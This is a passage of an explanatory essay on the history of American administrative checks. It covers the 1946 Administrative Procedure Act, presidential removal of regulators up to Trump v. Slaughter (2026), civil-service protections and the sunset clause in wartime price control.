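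Congress dropped administrative reform after Pearl Harbor. The war then gave agencies much greater powers, and shortages, rationing and official blunders made limits on those powers more popular. The wartime price office once issued a 40,000-word order on how to butcher beef. The bar association's committee drafted a compromise between the two proposals of 1941, and its allies in Congress introduced it in June 1944. Most of the bargaining happened in private talks with the Truman administration, according to *Introduction to The Bremer-Kovacs Collection* (Bremer and Kovacs, 2022). Both houses passed the resulting bill by voice vote.

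| | Walter-Logan bill (vetoed 1940) | Administrative Procedure Act (1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Mostly the newer ones | Nearly all except the military |
| Making rules | Rules due within a year of each new statute, sometimes after public hearings | Public notice, written comments and a short explanation |
| Hearing cases | Panels of three agency employees, who could work as prosecutors on other cases | Examiners whom investigators and prosecutors cannot supervise |
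| Court review of a new rule | Immediate, but only on basic legal questions | Open to people the rule wrongs, and covers arbitrary decisions too |

### One rule, from proposal to courtroom

Suppose the agency in the earlier restaurant example is federal and wants every kitchen to keep raw meat below 40 degrees Fahrenheit.

An agency first publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, citing the statute that gives it the power and describing the proposed rule. Anyone can then send in written facts and arguments. If the agency proposed that restaurants keep their refrigerators at 40 degrees or below, a restaurant association might write that older ones cannot get below 45, and a university laboratory might send data on how fast bacteria grow at that temperature. The agency has to consider these comments but doesn't have to agree with them. It can keep the limit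 at 40, raise it to 45 or give old refrigerators an extra year. It then publishes the final rule with what the Act calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026) describes this notice-and-comment process as a real innovation. The best agencies had already consulted outsiders, but they had chosen whom to ask.

An inspector later finds a kitchen at 50 degrees, and the agency wants to close it. If the food statute requires a hearing on the record, the agency must tell the owner the time and place, the legal basis and the alleged facts. An examiner, now called an administrative law judge, hears the evidence, and the people prosecuting the owner cannot supervise the examiner or take part in the decision. The decision must rest on the record and include findings and reasons. The heads of the agency can still overrule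 the examiner. If the food statute doesn't require such a hearing, the Act gives the owner very little beyond a right to go to court. This is a big gap, because Congress decides statute by statute who gets a full hearing.

In court, the owner can make much the same arguments as the railroad in the wheat example, because the Act extended something close to the *Crowell* division of work to nearly every civilian agency. He can also argue that the agency skipped a required procedure. The substantial evidence test applies only after a formal hearing, so without one he has to show that the agency acted arbitrarily.

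### The exceptions

The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment and from the formal hearing requirements. The foreign affairs exception matters for AI because export controls are among the strongest powers Washington has over it. Notice and comment also does not apply to rules about grants, loans, benefits, contracts, public property or the government's own staff. An agency can skip the process when it issues a policy statement or explains how it reads a statute. It can also skip the process for "good cause", when it finds that consulting the public would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, as long as it publishes its reasons.

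A person harmed by a decision in one of these areas may still be able to sue, because court review has its own exceptions, which apply where another statute rules it out or the law leaves the matter to the agency's discretion. But someone who hears about a rule only after it takes effect has lost the chance to change it more easily beforehand. The exceptions also cover many of the powers that governments use in emergencies. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since an army cannot reasonably invite public comment on its battle plans.

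### Why 1946 and not 1940?

Kovacs argues that fear of dictatorship shaped the Act. She traces its main parts (court review, independent examiners, public procedures) to people who had described each one as a defence against authoritarian rule. This is good evidence of where the ideas came from, but weaker evidence of why the Act passed when it did. People voiced that fear most loudly from 1938 to 1940, when reform failed, and the official record of the 1946 Act hardly mentions dictatorship.

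The legal historian George Shepherd emphasises the bargaining instead. *Milestones in the Evolution of the Administrative State* (Dudley, 2021) summarises his account, in which the Act was a "fierce compromise" between supporters and opponents of the New Deal. The war pushed both sides towards a settlement, since neither wanted to seem willing to hurt the war effort for party advantage. Conservatives would have preferred stricter controls, but the administration refused, and Republicans offered no amendments for fear that the deal would collapse. Roosevelt's judicial appointments had also left liberals with less to fear from courts reviewing agency decisions, and conservatives with less to gain.

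McNollgast add a motive for the New Dealers that scholars often call political insurance. While Roosevelt was president, legislators who supported the New Deal had little reason to restrict agencies run by his appointees. By 1946 he was dead, Truman looked weak and a Republican might win in 1948. A Republican president with loosely controlled agencies could have dismantled the New Deal without asking Congress. Procedures that made policy hard to change would protect its programmes after the New Dealers lost power.

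The mechanism appears in a small model. Legislators agree on a policy *R₀*, but the agency, perhaps under a new president, prefers something else. It picks the rule *R* that maximises

V(R) − K(P) − f(|R − R₀|, P)

where *P* is the amount of procedure the law requires. *V* is the value of the rule to the agency, *K* is the basic cost of going through the procedure, and *f* is the extra cost of defending a rule that departs from what the legislators agreed. Both costs rise with *P*.

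Suppose Congress intended the meat limit to be 40 degrees and a new agency head, who is friendly to restaurants, wants 60. For simplicity, suppose that setting the limit at R causes the agency a loss of (R − 60)² for missing its preferred limit and p(R − 40)² for departing from Congress's, where *p* measures how demanding the procedure is. The agency minimizes its total loss by choosing (60 + 40p)/(1 + p). With no procedure, the limit is 60. If *p* is 1 it is 50, and if *p* is 3 it is 45. Procedure can therefore keep the limit closer to what Congress intended, even though no procedural rule mentions temperature.

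McNollgast conclude that a governing coalition will do without procedures only if its members want much the same policies and appoint officials who want them too. They argue that Republicans agreed to constrain a president they hoped to elect because they weren't sure of winning, because the Act would slow further New Deal rules in the meantime, and because they could repeal the programmes if they won both the presidency and Congress.

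The voting evidence covers only the 1940 bill, because nobody recorded the votes on the 1946 Act. In the House, Republicans supported Walter-Logan by 151 to 2 and southern Democrats by 84 to 21, while northern Democrats opposed it by 71 to 45. Legislators' views on economic policy, estimated from their voting records, strongly predicted how they voted, but their views on civil rights did not. This shows that the fight over procedure was partly about economic policy, an important part of the theory. The votes don't show why New Dealers changed sides in 1946. McNollgast infer from the circumstances that they did so to protect themselves, but quote no New Deal legislator who gave that reason.

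The dates also fit the theory poorly. The bill that became the Act reached Congress in June 1944, months before Roosevelt won a fourth term. Kovacs notes that his administration was already working on a compromise with the Senate Judiciary Committee, after a House investigation of wartime agencies began in 1943. Fear of a Republican president may explain why New Dealers accepted the final deal, but it can't explain why the talks began.

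### Rabkin's dissent

Rabkin thinks both the "fierce compromise" and the insurance story exaggerate how much the New Deal was at stake. The Congress that passed Walter-Logan had a solid majority of New Deal supporters, and the House vote supports his view, since more Democrats voted for the bill than against it. He also denies that the Act was a retreat from what critics had demanded in the 1930s. It owed more to the stricter minority of the Attorney General's committee than to the majority, and it separated judges from prosecutors more firmly than Walter-Logan would have. Carl McFarland, who had been an assistant attorney general under Roosevelt before joining that minority, said in 1946 that the Act met the bar association's main concerns.

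He also argues that if the Act had been a painful truce, we would expect one side to have tried to rewrite it after winning. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress from 1947, and again from 1953 with a Republican president, and they left the Act alone. So did the large Democratic majorities of the 1960s.

Rabkin is persuasive about the text, but the insurance theory would predict the Act's survival. A party that wins one election and may lose the next has good reason to keep the Act in force. The theory also adds to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a single elite faces a single society. Here the elite had two halves that took turns in office, and one of them had reason to accept a check only when it expected to lose office and become subject to the power itself.

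### Can there be too much procedure?

In an essay on the website of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Mechanick regards the 1946 Act as broadly successful but criticises the requirements added later. From the 1960s, reformers angry about pesticides, strip mines and highways built through city neighbourhoods added many procedures in the hope of forcing better decisions. Mechanick doubts that weaknesses in the Act had caused these problems, and he argues that flawed procedure has since obstructed useful projects and helped autocratic government.

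The law professor Nicholas Bagley argued similarly in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that the public judges government partly by whether it gets things done, and that delay tends to help those who want government to do less. He has also argued that courts are too ready to assume they can review whatever an agency does.

In the model, an agency bears the basic cost, *K*, whatever rule it chooses, including the one Congress intended. If *K* exceeds the value of the rule, even a loyal agency will issue nothing. Procedure strong enough to stop a hostile president from undoing a programme can therefore also stop a friendly one from improving it.

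Plenty of evidence shows that the layers have grown. Kovacs says federal courts have built a much more complicated process on top of the Act's few lines about rulemaking. Dudley recounts how presidents have added to it too. In 1978, Jimmy Carter ordered agencies to analyse the effects of their rules and choose the least burdensome option. In 1981, Ronald Reagan went further by requiring benefits to outweigh costs and having the White House review rules before agencies issued them.

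It is harder to tell how much these layers slow the government down. Dudley also reports that agencies still issue thousands of regulations a year, and that the federal code of regulations runs to more than 185,000 pages, about four times the length of the laws Congress has passed. That makes general paralysis unlikely, although the few rules that matter most could still face long delays. Some layers are also worth the delay. An agency that has to compare costs and benefits in public may drop a bad rule, which a measure of delay would count as a loss.

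### The president outside the Act

Kovacs has the opposite worry, that the Act has failed to restrain the president, whom its supporters feared most. Its definition of an agency exempts Congress and the courts but doesn't mention the president, and she thinks it should therefore cover him. The Supreme Court held otherwise in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), so when a statute gives a power directly to the president, he can use it without notice, comment or full court review. Her examples include Donald Trump's order barring immigrants without health insurance and his diversion of billions of dollars to a border wall. She also objects to presidents dictating decisions that Congress gave to somebody else, as she says Barack Obama did on immigration enforcement.

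These cases show a gap, though the rival Walter-Logan bill of 1940 would not have closed it, since it expressly exempted the president. They show less about how well the Act works when a president has to act through an agency's rules. McNollgast point out that when Reagan's appointees tried to roll back regulations in the 1980s, courts hindered them, much as the New Dealers of 1946 would have wished.

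Kovacs also connects the two complaints, arguing that presidents became more inclined to act alone as courts made rulemaking slower. This is plausible, but presidents have had other reasons to act alone, including a Congress that struggles to pass even its budgets on time. If she is right, adding steps to rulemaking could weaken the check by driving decisions out of the process.

Presidents can also influence an agency by choosing the people who run it, without changing its procedures. The number of political appointees has risen since 1946 to almost 4,000. Apart from some protection for hearing examiners, the Act does not cover who may hire or dismiss the officials who must follow it.

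## Who can dismiss the regulators: commissions and the civil service

An official who can easily be dismissed will hesitate to refuse an order. Between 1883 and 1940, Congress protected American officials from that pressure in two ways. It put some regulators under commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for stated causes, and it had most lower posts filled by examination instead of party loyalty. Neither protection is strictly a check, because the protected officials work inside the regulator. But both make it harder for a president to treat every agency's powers as his own, and they keep officials in place who can refuse an unlawful order or tell Congress about it.

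### The commission of 1914

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". The president chose its five members and the Senate confirmed them. They served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The president could dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same words Congress had used for the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. The justices of the U.S. Supreme Court discussed this design at length in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which ended it.

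Staggered terms slowed a president's control of the commission. Congress gave the first five members terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and every later term ran for seven. If everybody serves to the end, between two and four seats fall vacant in any four-year presidency, just under three on average. A new president therefore inherits his predecessor's commission, usually gains a majority after a few years, and never gets more than three seats for his own party. These limits depend on the rule about dismissal, because a president who can fire members at will doesn't have to wait for their terms to end, and he can get round the party limit by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

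Franklin Roosevelt tested the rule in 1933 when he fired William Humphrey without giving a cause. Humphrey, a Herbert Hoover appointee who had called his own commission a "bureaucracy gone insane" and was unsympathetic to the New Deal, had refused to resign. He died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

The precedent seemed to favour Roosevelt. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, in language broad enough to cover every executive official he appointed. But in May 1935 the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They said the FTC exercised no executive power. In their view it helped Congress by filling in the details of a general law and helped the courts by deciding cases, so its members had to be free of the president's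 control.

The ruling infuriated Roosevelt, and one of his advisers thought it did more to provoke the court-packing plan than his other defeats that year. Congress took it as permission to protect other regulators from dismissal. Within weeks the House had written the same protection into the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of agencies with similar rules followed.

### Merit hiring

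The federal government adopted merit hiring before it created its first regulator. For much of the nineteenth century, a new president gave federal jobs to his supporters, who often had to pay part of their salaries to the party. In 1881, a man who believed the Republicans owed him a post shot President James Garfield. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 required competitive examinations for some jobs and forbade firing employees for refusing to give money or do political work.

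The Act covered only about a tenth of federal employees at first, but it let presidents add more by order. Several did so shortly before leaving office, which kept their own appointees in place. Congress had a similar motive. Republicans lost the House in November 1882 and passed the Act before the new members arrived. McNollgast see the same insurance motive behind the Administrative Procedure Act, passed about sixty years later.

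Hiring by examination did not protect federal employees from being fired, so in 1897 President William McKinley barred dismissals without just cause and written charges. Congress put a similar rule into law in 1912. By the early 1930s the merit system had grown to cover about four fifths of federal employees, but the share fell to about three fifths by 1936 because Congress let most of the agencies created under the New Deal hire outside the system.

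Predictably, investigators found in 1938 that relief officials in several states were pressing people on public works jobs to support particular candidates. Congress responded with the Hatch Act of 1939, which banned most federal employees from taking an active part in campaigns. The ban also protected employees from bosses who demanded campaign work. In 1940 Congress allowed Roosevelt to bring most of the exempt jobs into the merit system. The fastest-growing part of the government had gone without these protections for about seven years, while the older parts had kept them throughout.

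### Bureau chiefs with allies

Some officials were hard to dismiss even though they had no fixed term. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, describes how a few federal bureaus between 1862 and 1928 regularly got their way against politicians' wishes. Their chiefs had different goals from the politicians, and their staff could do things nobody else in government could. They also had a good reputation among many unconnected groups, so opponents could not credibly call them the tool of one interest, and a politician who fought them stood to lose votes in several places at once.

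Harvey Wiley ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture. In 1902 he began feeding borax and other food preservatives to young volunteers to see whether they fell ill, and newspapers named them the Poison Squad. He built support among women's clubs, doctors, state food inspectors and some manufacturers whose products were already pure. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and gave his bureau much of the work of enforcing it. In 1911 rivals in the department tried to force him out over the way he had paid an outside expert, and the Attorney General agreed that he should go. Wiley's supporters protested, and President William Howard Taft cleared him.

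Taft had fired Gifford Pinchot, head of the Forest Service, twenty months earlier. Pinchot was at least as popular as Wiley, but he had publicly accused a cabinet secretary of favouring private interests in his handling of Alaskan coal land, and Taft thought he had no choice. The dismissal helped to split Taft's party. He replaced Pinchot with one of Pinchot's close allies, so the Forest Service's policy changed relatively little.

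Reputation, then, makes officials harder to fire but doesn't prevent it. It also takes years to earn, so an agency created in a crisis won't have it when its powers are newest. And a popular bureau can be as hard for Congress to restrain as for a president. Carpenter's cases include the Post Office, where the moral campaigner Anthony Comstock, supported by reform societies, spent decades seizing mail he considered obscene, including information about contraception.

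### The "headless fourth branch"

In January 1937, Roosevelt's Committee on Administrative Management, chaired by Louis Brownlow, opposed the commissions' independence. It called them a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government" and "a haphazard deposit of irresponsible agencies", and complained that Congress had already created a dozen of them outside the president's control. It proposed moving them into ordinary departments, where a cabinet secretary would direct their policy and administration, while a separate section, free of the secretary's control, would decide individual cases.

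Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted the Brownlow committee in 2026 in support of presidential control. *The Antifascist Roots of Presidential Administration* (Rosenblum 2022) makes the committee look much less like an advocate of an unchecked president. Earlier reformers, including the young Woodrow Wilson, had seen the separation of powers as a design flaw in American government. The committee accepted it and tried to reproduce it inside the executive branch, with checks covering the agencies, the civil service and the government's accounts.

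Rosenblum attributes the change largely to fascism. At a conference in Warsaw in 1936, committee members argued with a fascist intellectual, an encounter Brownlow later called "the Battle of Warsaw". The argument pushed them to work out how a powerful president would differ from a dictator. They feared a government that had become an extension of one man's personality, so they wanted the president to direct the agencies but to have people around him who were not personally beholden to him.

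This reading is persuasive, because the plan's separate judging sections make little sense if the aim was total control. Still, the plan would have given the president control over the commissions' rules, and Congress did not trust him with that. In April 1938 the House sent a weakened reorganisation bill back to committee by 204 votes to 196.

The Reorganization Act of 1939 was much narrower. It gave Roosevelt new assistants and let him move agencies around, except for the main independent commissions. His plans took effect unless both houses voted them down within 60 days, and his power to reorganize expired in early 1941. Congress wrote similar vetoes into other laws nearly 300 times over the next decades, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not override officials without passing a new law.

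### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had the power to fire them, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

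Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can't carry out every law himself and so needs assistants. The president can't answer to voters for assistants he is unable to remove. In Roberts's view, the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies under some 80 statutes, so the president must be able to dismiss its members. Roberts cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, the public can't tell whom to blame. He added that protecting commissioners from dismissal doesn't free their agencies from politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence the president loses.

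Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not address dismissal except by impeachment. She argued that the 1789 debate in the First Congress, on which the majority relied heavily, settled only whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal and left open whether a law could limit the grounds. She also argued that the FTC had changed little since 1935, when it could already investigate, make rules and prosecute.

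She pointed out that the FTC already had some accountability to the president, who chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a member who neglected the job. Its priorities had clearly shifted from one administration to the next. But the president could not fire a member for ruling against a friend or failing to pursue an enemy.

Humphrey is a good example for the majority. Voters voted Hoover out in a landslide, yet a Hoover appointee who despised the agency could have kept his vote there until 1938. But blame restrains a president only if voters notice a decision and can punish him for it. They get one vote every four years on everything from wars to petrol prices, and a president in his second term can't run again. Roberts's argument is therefore strongest for large, visible policies and weak for an investigation of one company, which few voters will hear about.

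Gorsuch joined the majority but explained at length why the result worried him. The powers of the fourth branch "still exist", he wrote, and now belong to the president. Congress had delegated them by simple majorities, quite possibly because it believed the commissioners would be independent. It would probably need two thirds of both houses to take the powers back, because a president would veto the attempt. A company out of favour might now face the broadcasting, trade and financial regulators at once, all taking direction from the president. He wants judges to stop Congress from delegating so much lawmaking and judging.

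### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) by five votes to four. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025 over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The majority held that governors remain protected from removal without cause, that courts can review whether a president has "cause", and that the cause must be substantial. Cook was also entitled to see the evidence and answer it, and a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that requirement. She stayed in office while the case continued, and the justices left it to lower courts to establish what she had done.

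They justified the exception with history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816 with directors whom the president mostly could not control, because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Slaughter*. If the Constitution puts all executive power under one person, a long tradition of exceptions in banking should not matter, and if tradition does matter, the commissions had 139 years of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

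The exception will be difficult to extend. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that courts may now look for a founding-era predecessor before they let other officials keep such protection. A regulator for a new technology such as AI would have none. Congress also could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve. *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, notes the majority's statement that Congress may not assign the Federal Reserve powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

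| Officials | Can the president dismiss them at will after June 2026? |
|---|---|
| Members of the FTC | Yes |
| Members of other commissions that make rules or prosecute | Very probably |
| Federal Reserve governors | No, only for a substantial cause and after a chance to reply |
| Tax Court judges | The justices left this open |
| Officials whom agency heads appoint, and the judges who hear cases inside agencies | Open, and older rulings allow some protection |
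| Career civil servants | Open, and federal law still protects most of them |

### What Congress can still use

Congress can no longer directly protect most commissioners from dismissal, but it can still decide how agencies work. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the options. Congress can take powers back, split an agency up or add procedures like those of the Administrative Procedure Act, which the Supreme Court has never questioned. It can require Senate approval for more officials. It can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts.

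Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. At least one member from outside his party then has to agree. The president could stop the commission from acting by firing the other two members, since the remaining three couldn't cast four votes. But he couldn't direct it without outside agreement unless the Senate confirmed replacements who nominally belonged to the other party and shared his views. A quorum requirement works in much the same way. The FTC was down to two members by the time of the ruling, and a quorum of three would have stopped it from acting until the Senate confirmed another.

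These rules suit a regulator that might do too much, but they don't help when the president wants it to do nothing. The Congressional Research Service warns that they could leave agencies slow or unable to act. They would also have to become law, and a president would have strong reason to veto them.

### Civil servants in 2026

The president has meanwhile been loosening the other protection, which covers the career civil service. In 2020 Trump created a category called Schedule F for career staff whose work influences policy, and Joe Biden revoked it the next year. Trump revived the idea on his first day back in office in January 2025. A February 2026 rule gave staff in the renamed category different rights to notice and appeal if their agency fires them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

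An order of 3 June 2026 moved the first employees into Schedule Policy/Career, which allows the president to dismiss them at will. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 8,000 of them, while Government Executive's *Trump signs order moving thousands of federal employees into Schedule F* (2026) gives figures from roughly 8,000 to nearly 10,000. The administration had first expected about 50,000. Even the higher figure is well under 1 per cent of the federal civilian workforce, but these are the people who draft rules and advise on them.

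Trump's argument for making agency staff easier to fire resembles the majority's in *Slaughter*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, he says job protection let a "deep state" resist an elected president's policies. He is right that career staff can delay policies they dislike. Opponents say the change erodes the independence of a professional workforce. The power to fire obstructive officials could also be used to fire those who report that a rule has no legal basis.

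The order's narrow scope may be partly tactical. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* reports that the White House says it has no imminent plans to go further, which its critics doubt. It also reports that courts had paused some of the lawsuits until the final order came out. On 24 June challengers filed Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which argues that Congress meant the exception for policy posts to cover political appointees, not career staff.

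Career staff outside the new category can still challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a commission whose members were themselves protected from dismissal. Trump fired one of them, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while she sued because it thought the board probably exercises considerable executive power. If that view holds after *Slaughter*, civil servants who say the president fired them unlawfully will appeal to board members he can also fire.

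## Powers that expire: American price control, 1942 to 1947

A **sunset clause** ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so even a president who can dismiss every official in an agency can't use the power after it expires. Congress put one in the Emergency Price Control Act, which Roosevelt signed on 30 January 1942, less than two months after Pearl Harbor. The Act let one official, the head of the Office of Price Administration (OPA), cap the price of most things Americans bought. Hayek warned about this kind of control, but most of it was gone five years later.

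### Price control in every town

Roosevelt had created the agency's forerunner by executive order in April 1941. Nathanson's *The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* reports that officials issued 105 price schedules before the Act took effect and had almost no contact with the courts. The Act added penalties, and in April 1942 the OPA froze most prices at the level each seller had charged in March.

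At its peak the Office of Price Administration capped the prices of more than 80 per cent of goods and services in the private economy, according to its *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report* (1947). It controlled rents in areas where over three quarters of Americans lived, and it ran 13 rationing programmes. Its rules covered bananas, dry cleaning, women's coats and industrial alcohol.

Time's *The New OPA* counted 48,500 paid employees and 50,000 volunteers at the Office of Price Administration in 1943. About 5,500 local boards of volunteers handled rationing, according to the La Crosse Public Library Archives. Chester Bowles, who took over the agency late that year, said in a statement held by Utah Digital Newspapers that four out of five people connected with it were unpaid. If the paid staff had stayed the same size, there would have been nearly 200,000 volunteers, so either many more people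 had joined or the two counts defined a volunteer differently. The volunteers made price control cheap, at less than $1.40 a year for each American. Because of them, people often dealt with a neighbour instead of a federal official.

The OPA began more than 280,000 enforcement actions, including lawsuits, injunctions and nearly 14,000 federal criminal prosecutions. Courts sent almost 3,000 people to prison for breaking the rules.

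### What the 1942 Act required

The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1943. The president could end it sooner by proclamation, and the two houses of Congress could end it together, without his signature. The Supreme Court's later ruling in *Chadha* would bar that second method now, so a similar law today would depend more on its expiry date as a check.

When a president wants to keep a power that Congress has turned against, an expiry date means the president, not Congress, has to win a vote. If the law is permanent, Congress has to repeal it over his veto, which in the 1940s took 290 of 435 representatives and 64 of 96 senators if everybody voted. If the law is about to expire, the president needs a new one, and either 218 representatives or 49 senators can block it. A sunset clause therefore largely solves the problem that worried Justice Gorsuch in *Slaughter*, provided Congress includes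 it in the original grant.

Unlike most New Deal agencies, the OPA had to hire under the civil-service laws. It also had to report to Congress at least every 90 days. When setting a price ceiling, the administrator had to consult the industry where practicable and publish his reasons.

The administrator did not have to hold a hearing before setting a price ceiling. Nathanson, one of the agency's lawyers, explained that the agency could not wait for one, and that a long public debate would encourage speculators to buy before the ceiling took effect. Sellers therefore had to object afterwards, by filing a protest with the agency, usually in writing, within 60 days of the rule's issue. The administrator then had to grant the protest, deny it, or allow a hearing or further evidence. A seller who lost had 30 days to file a complaint with a new court, the Emergency Court of Appeals.

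Only the emergency court, and the Supreme Court on appeal, could decide whether a price rule was valid. The emergency court could strike down a rule that was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious, but it could not suspend one while it considered the case. If a seller won, the ruling did not take effect for 30 days, or until the Supreme Court had finished with the case.

The single court was meant to stop scattered judges from wrecking a national system, as many had tried to do to the New Deal. The risk was real, since a federal judge in Georgia held the rent provisions unconstitutional in 1943, and Duryea (2022), in *Crumbs of Judicial Relief*, counted 17 rulings against the agency in 64 federal district court cases.

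But the arrangement also let allies of the government judge its actions. Chief Justice Harlan Stone chose the judges, and the first three were all known New Dealers. Days after their appointment, the OPA's general counsel sent them draft rules of procedure, and he and Nathanson later went over the court's version with its chief judge, Fred Vinson. Vinson left within about a year to run the Office of Economic Stabilization, which helped direct the fight against inflation. An agency that helps write the rules of the court reviewing it has a clear advantage, even if the judges are honest.

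### Armour's beef

Farm interests had kept price controls off live cattle, but the OPA capped the price of carcasses. Armour & Company, a meatpacker and one of the largest firms in the country, said the ceiling was below what a carcass cost to produce. The agency replied that packers made money overall because they also sold by-products such as lard.

Armour protested, lost, and went to the emergency court in 1943. The judges said that a company's overall profit was not enough to justify making it sell one product at a loss. They sent the case back and told the administrator to consider whether the ceiling would discourage firms from producing beef, which the government needed for the war.

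The case returned in 1945. This time the judges agreed that the administrator could consider profits across all of a packer's products, but they found that the ceiling was still hindering production. The administrator argued that the only fair comparison was with peacetime profits, which Armour was exceeding. The judges rejected this argument and sent the case back again. The ceiling had remained in force throughout. About a year later, prosecutors charged Armour and several employees with dozens of price violations, and a court found them guilty of 17.

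Few sellers could afford a fight like this. By the end of May 1947, people had filed 409 complaints with the court, 293 about prices and 116 about rents. Of the 376 decided or settled by then, 60 (16 per cent) went at least partly against the agency.

Sellers and landlords did better in Duryea's figures for the war years, winning something in 23 of 109 decisions. They won only 2 of the first 29 cases, in 1942 and 1943, but about a quarter of those in 1944. The judges seem to have become stricter with the agency as victory looked more certain. Duryea thinks the court found no significant error in the agency's decision-making until April 1944. Congress created the power and the court together, but on this evidence the check took about two years to work properly.

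The small number of cases is also worrying. Vinson had expected a "flood of protests", and two of his colleagues attributed its absence to patriotism and careful officials. Duryea suspects that cost and paperwork also kept people away, although the judges travelled to the parties. Three of them once went to Alabama to decide whether a new outdoor toilet was a "major capital improvement" that justified a higher rent. In the year to mid-1945 the court received 93 appeals, while the OPA filed 28,000 cases in federal district courts. Most of those defendants may not have objected to the rule itself, but the gap is still very large.

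### Yakus and the rule he could not challenge

Albert Yakus ran a Boston company that sold beef wholesale. The OPA issued new beef ceilings on 10 December 1942, and over the next five weeks he sold forequarters of beef above them. The deadline for protesting the ceilings passed in early February, and a grand jury indicted him on 24 February. At his trial, his lawyers offered an expert witness to testify that an efficient dealer could not obey the ceilings without selling below cost. The judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant, because the Act let only the emergency court consider whether a rule was valid. The jury convicted Yakus, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison and a $1,000 fine.

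The trial record in the First Circuit's *Albert Yakus v. United States of America* makes Yakus less sympathetic than he first appears. All three sales behind his conviction work out to 32 cents a pound. His own expert put the cost of the best forequarters at just under 25 cents, excluding shrinkage and any return on the slaughterer's capital. So even if the ceiling was too low, Yakus was probably charging well above his costs.

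The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in March 1944. Stone wrote for the majority that the Act did not force Yakus to keep selling beef at a loss. He could have protested within 60 days and asked for more time to present evidence. A jury had still decided whether he wilfully broke the rule. Stone left open what would happen if a rule was unconstitutional on its face, or if a court convicted someone still pursuing a protest.

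Justice Wiley Rutledge, joined by Frank Murphy, objected that a defendant could go to prison for breaking a rule that might be unlawful, after a trial in which the judge was forbidden to consider whether it was. He thought missing a short deadline in a civil procedure should not deprive anyone of a full defence against a criminal charge. He warned that the method was "bound to spawn progeny", because Congress could use it for almost any crime, and for statutes as well as regulations.

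Rutledge also denied that price control required barring defendants from challenging the rules at trial. The rules would stay in force until a court finally struck them down, and the OPA could get injunctions and have people punished for defying those injunctions. Sellers therefore could not have ignored the ceilings in the meantime, even if such challenges had been allowed. He found Yakus's own evidence weak. It showed at most that Boston wholesalers were losing money, and Congress had promised a fair margin only to the trade in general.

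Stone's argument is convincing for a dealer who knew about the rule and ignored the deadline, as Yakus may have. It is much weaker for a small shopkeeper who first learned of a rule in its third month, too late to raise an objection that had existed from the start. In *Yakus and the Administrative State*, Conde and Greve (2015) criticise the Court for upholding the conviction without giving Yakus a chance to contest the rules. He did have an earlier chance, but many people in his position would first have had a lawyer, and a strong reason to use one, at trial.

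### Renewal as a chance to rewrite the law

Congress answered part of Rutledge's objection three months later, when the Act was about to expire.

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June 1943 | Congress extended the Act in October 1942, nearly nine months early |
| 30 June 1944 | Congress renewed it on the last day, with many amendments |
| 30 June 1945 | Congress renewed it for another year |
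| 30 June 1946 | The Act lapsed, and Congress revived it on 25 July |
| 30 June 1947 | The agency had closed a month earlier |

The first deadline was not a real test, because Congress extended it in a law that also widened the government's powers over wages and prices. By the second, OPA had powerful enemies. In 1943 the House set up a special committee to investigate executive agencies, led by Howard Smith, a conservative Virginia Democrat. The committee's report that November called OPA rules "illegal, absurd, useless, and conflicting". The committee accused OPA of legislating by regulation and of running a nationwide system of tribunals that judged citizens without due process. Anyone who got through this process, it said, would reach a court that offered "only the crumbs of judicial relief". OPA replied that it usually won in court, which it took as proof that it was obeying the law.

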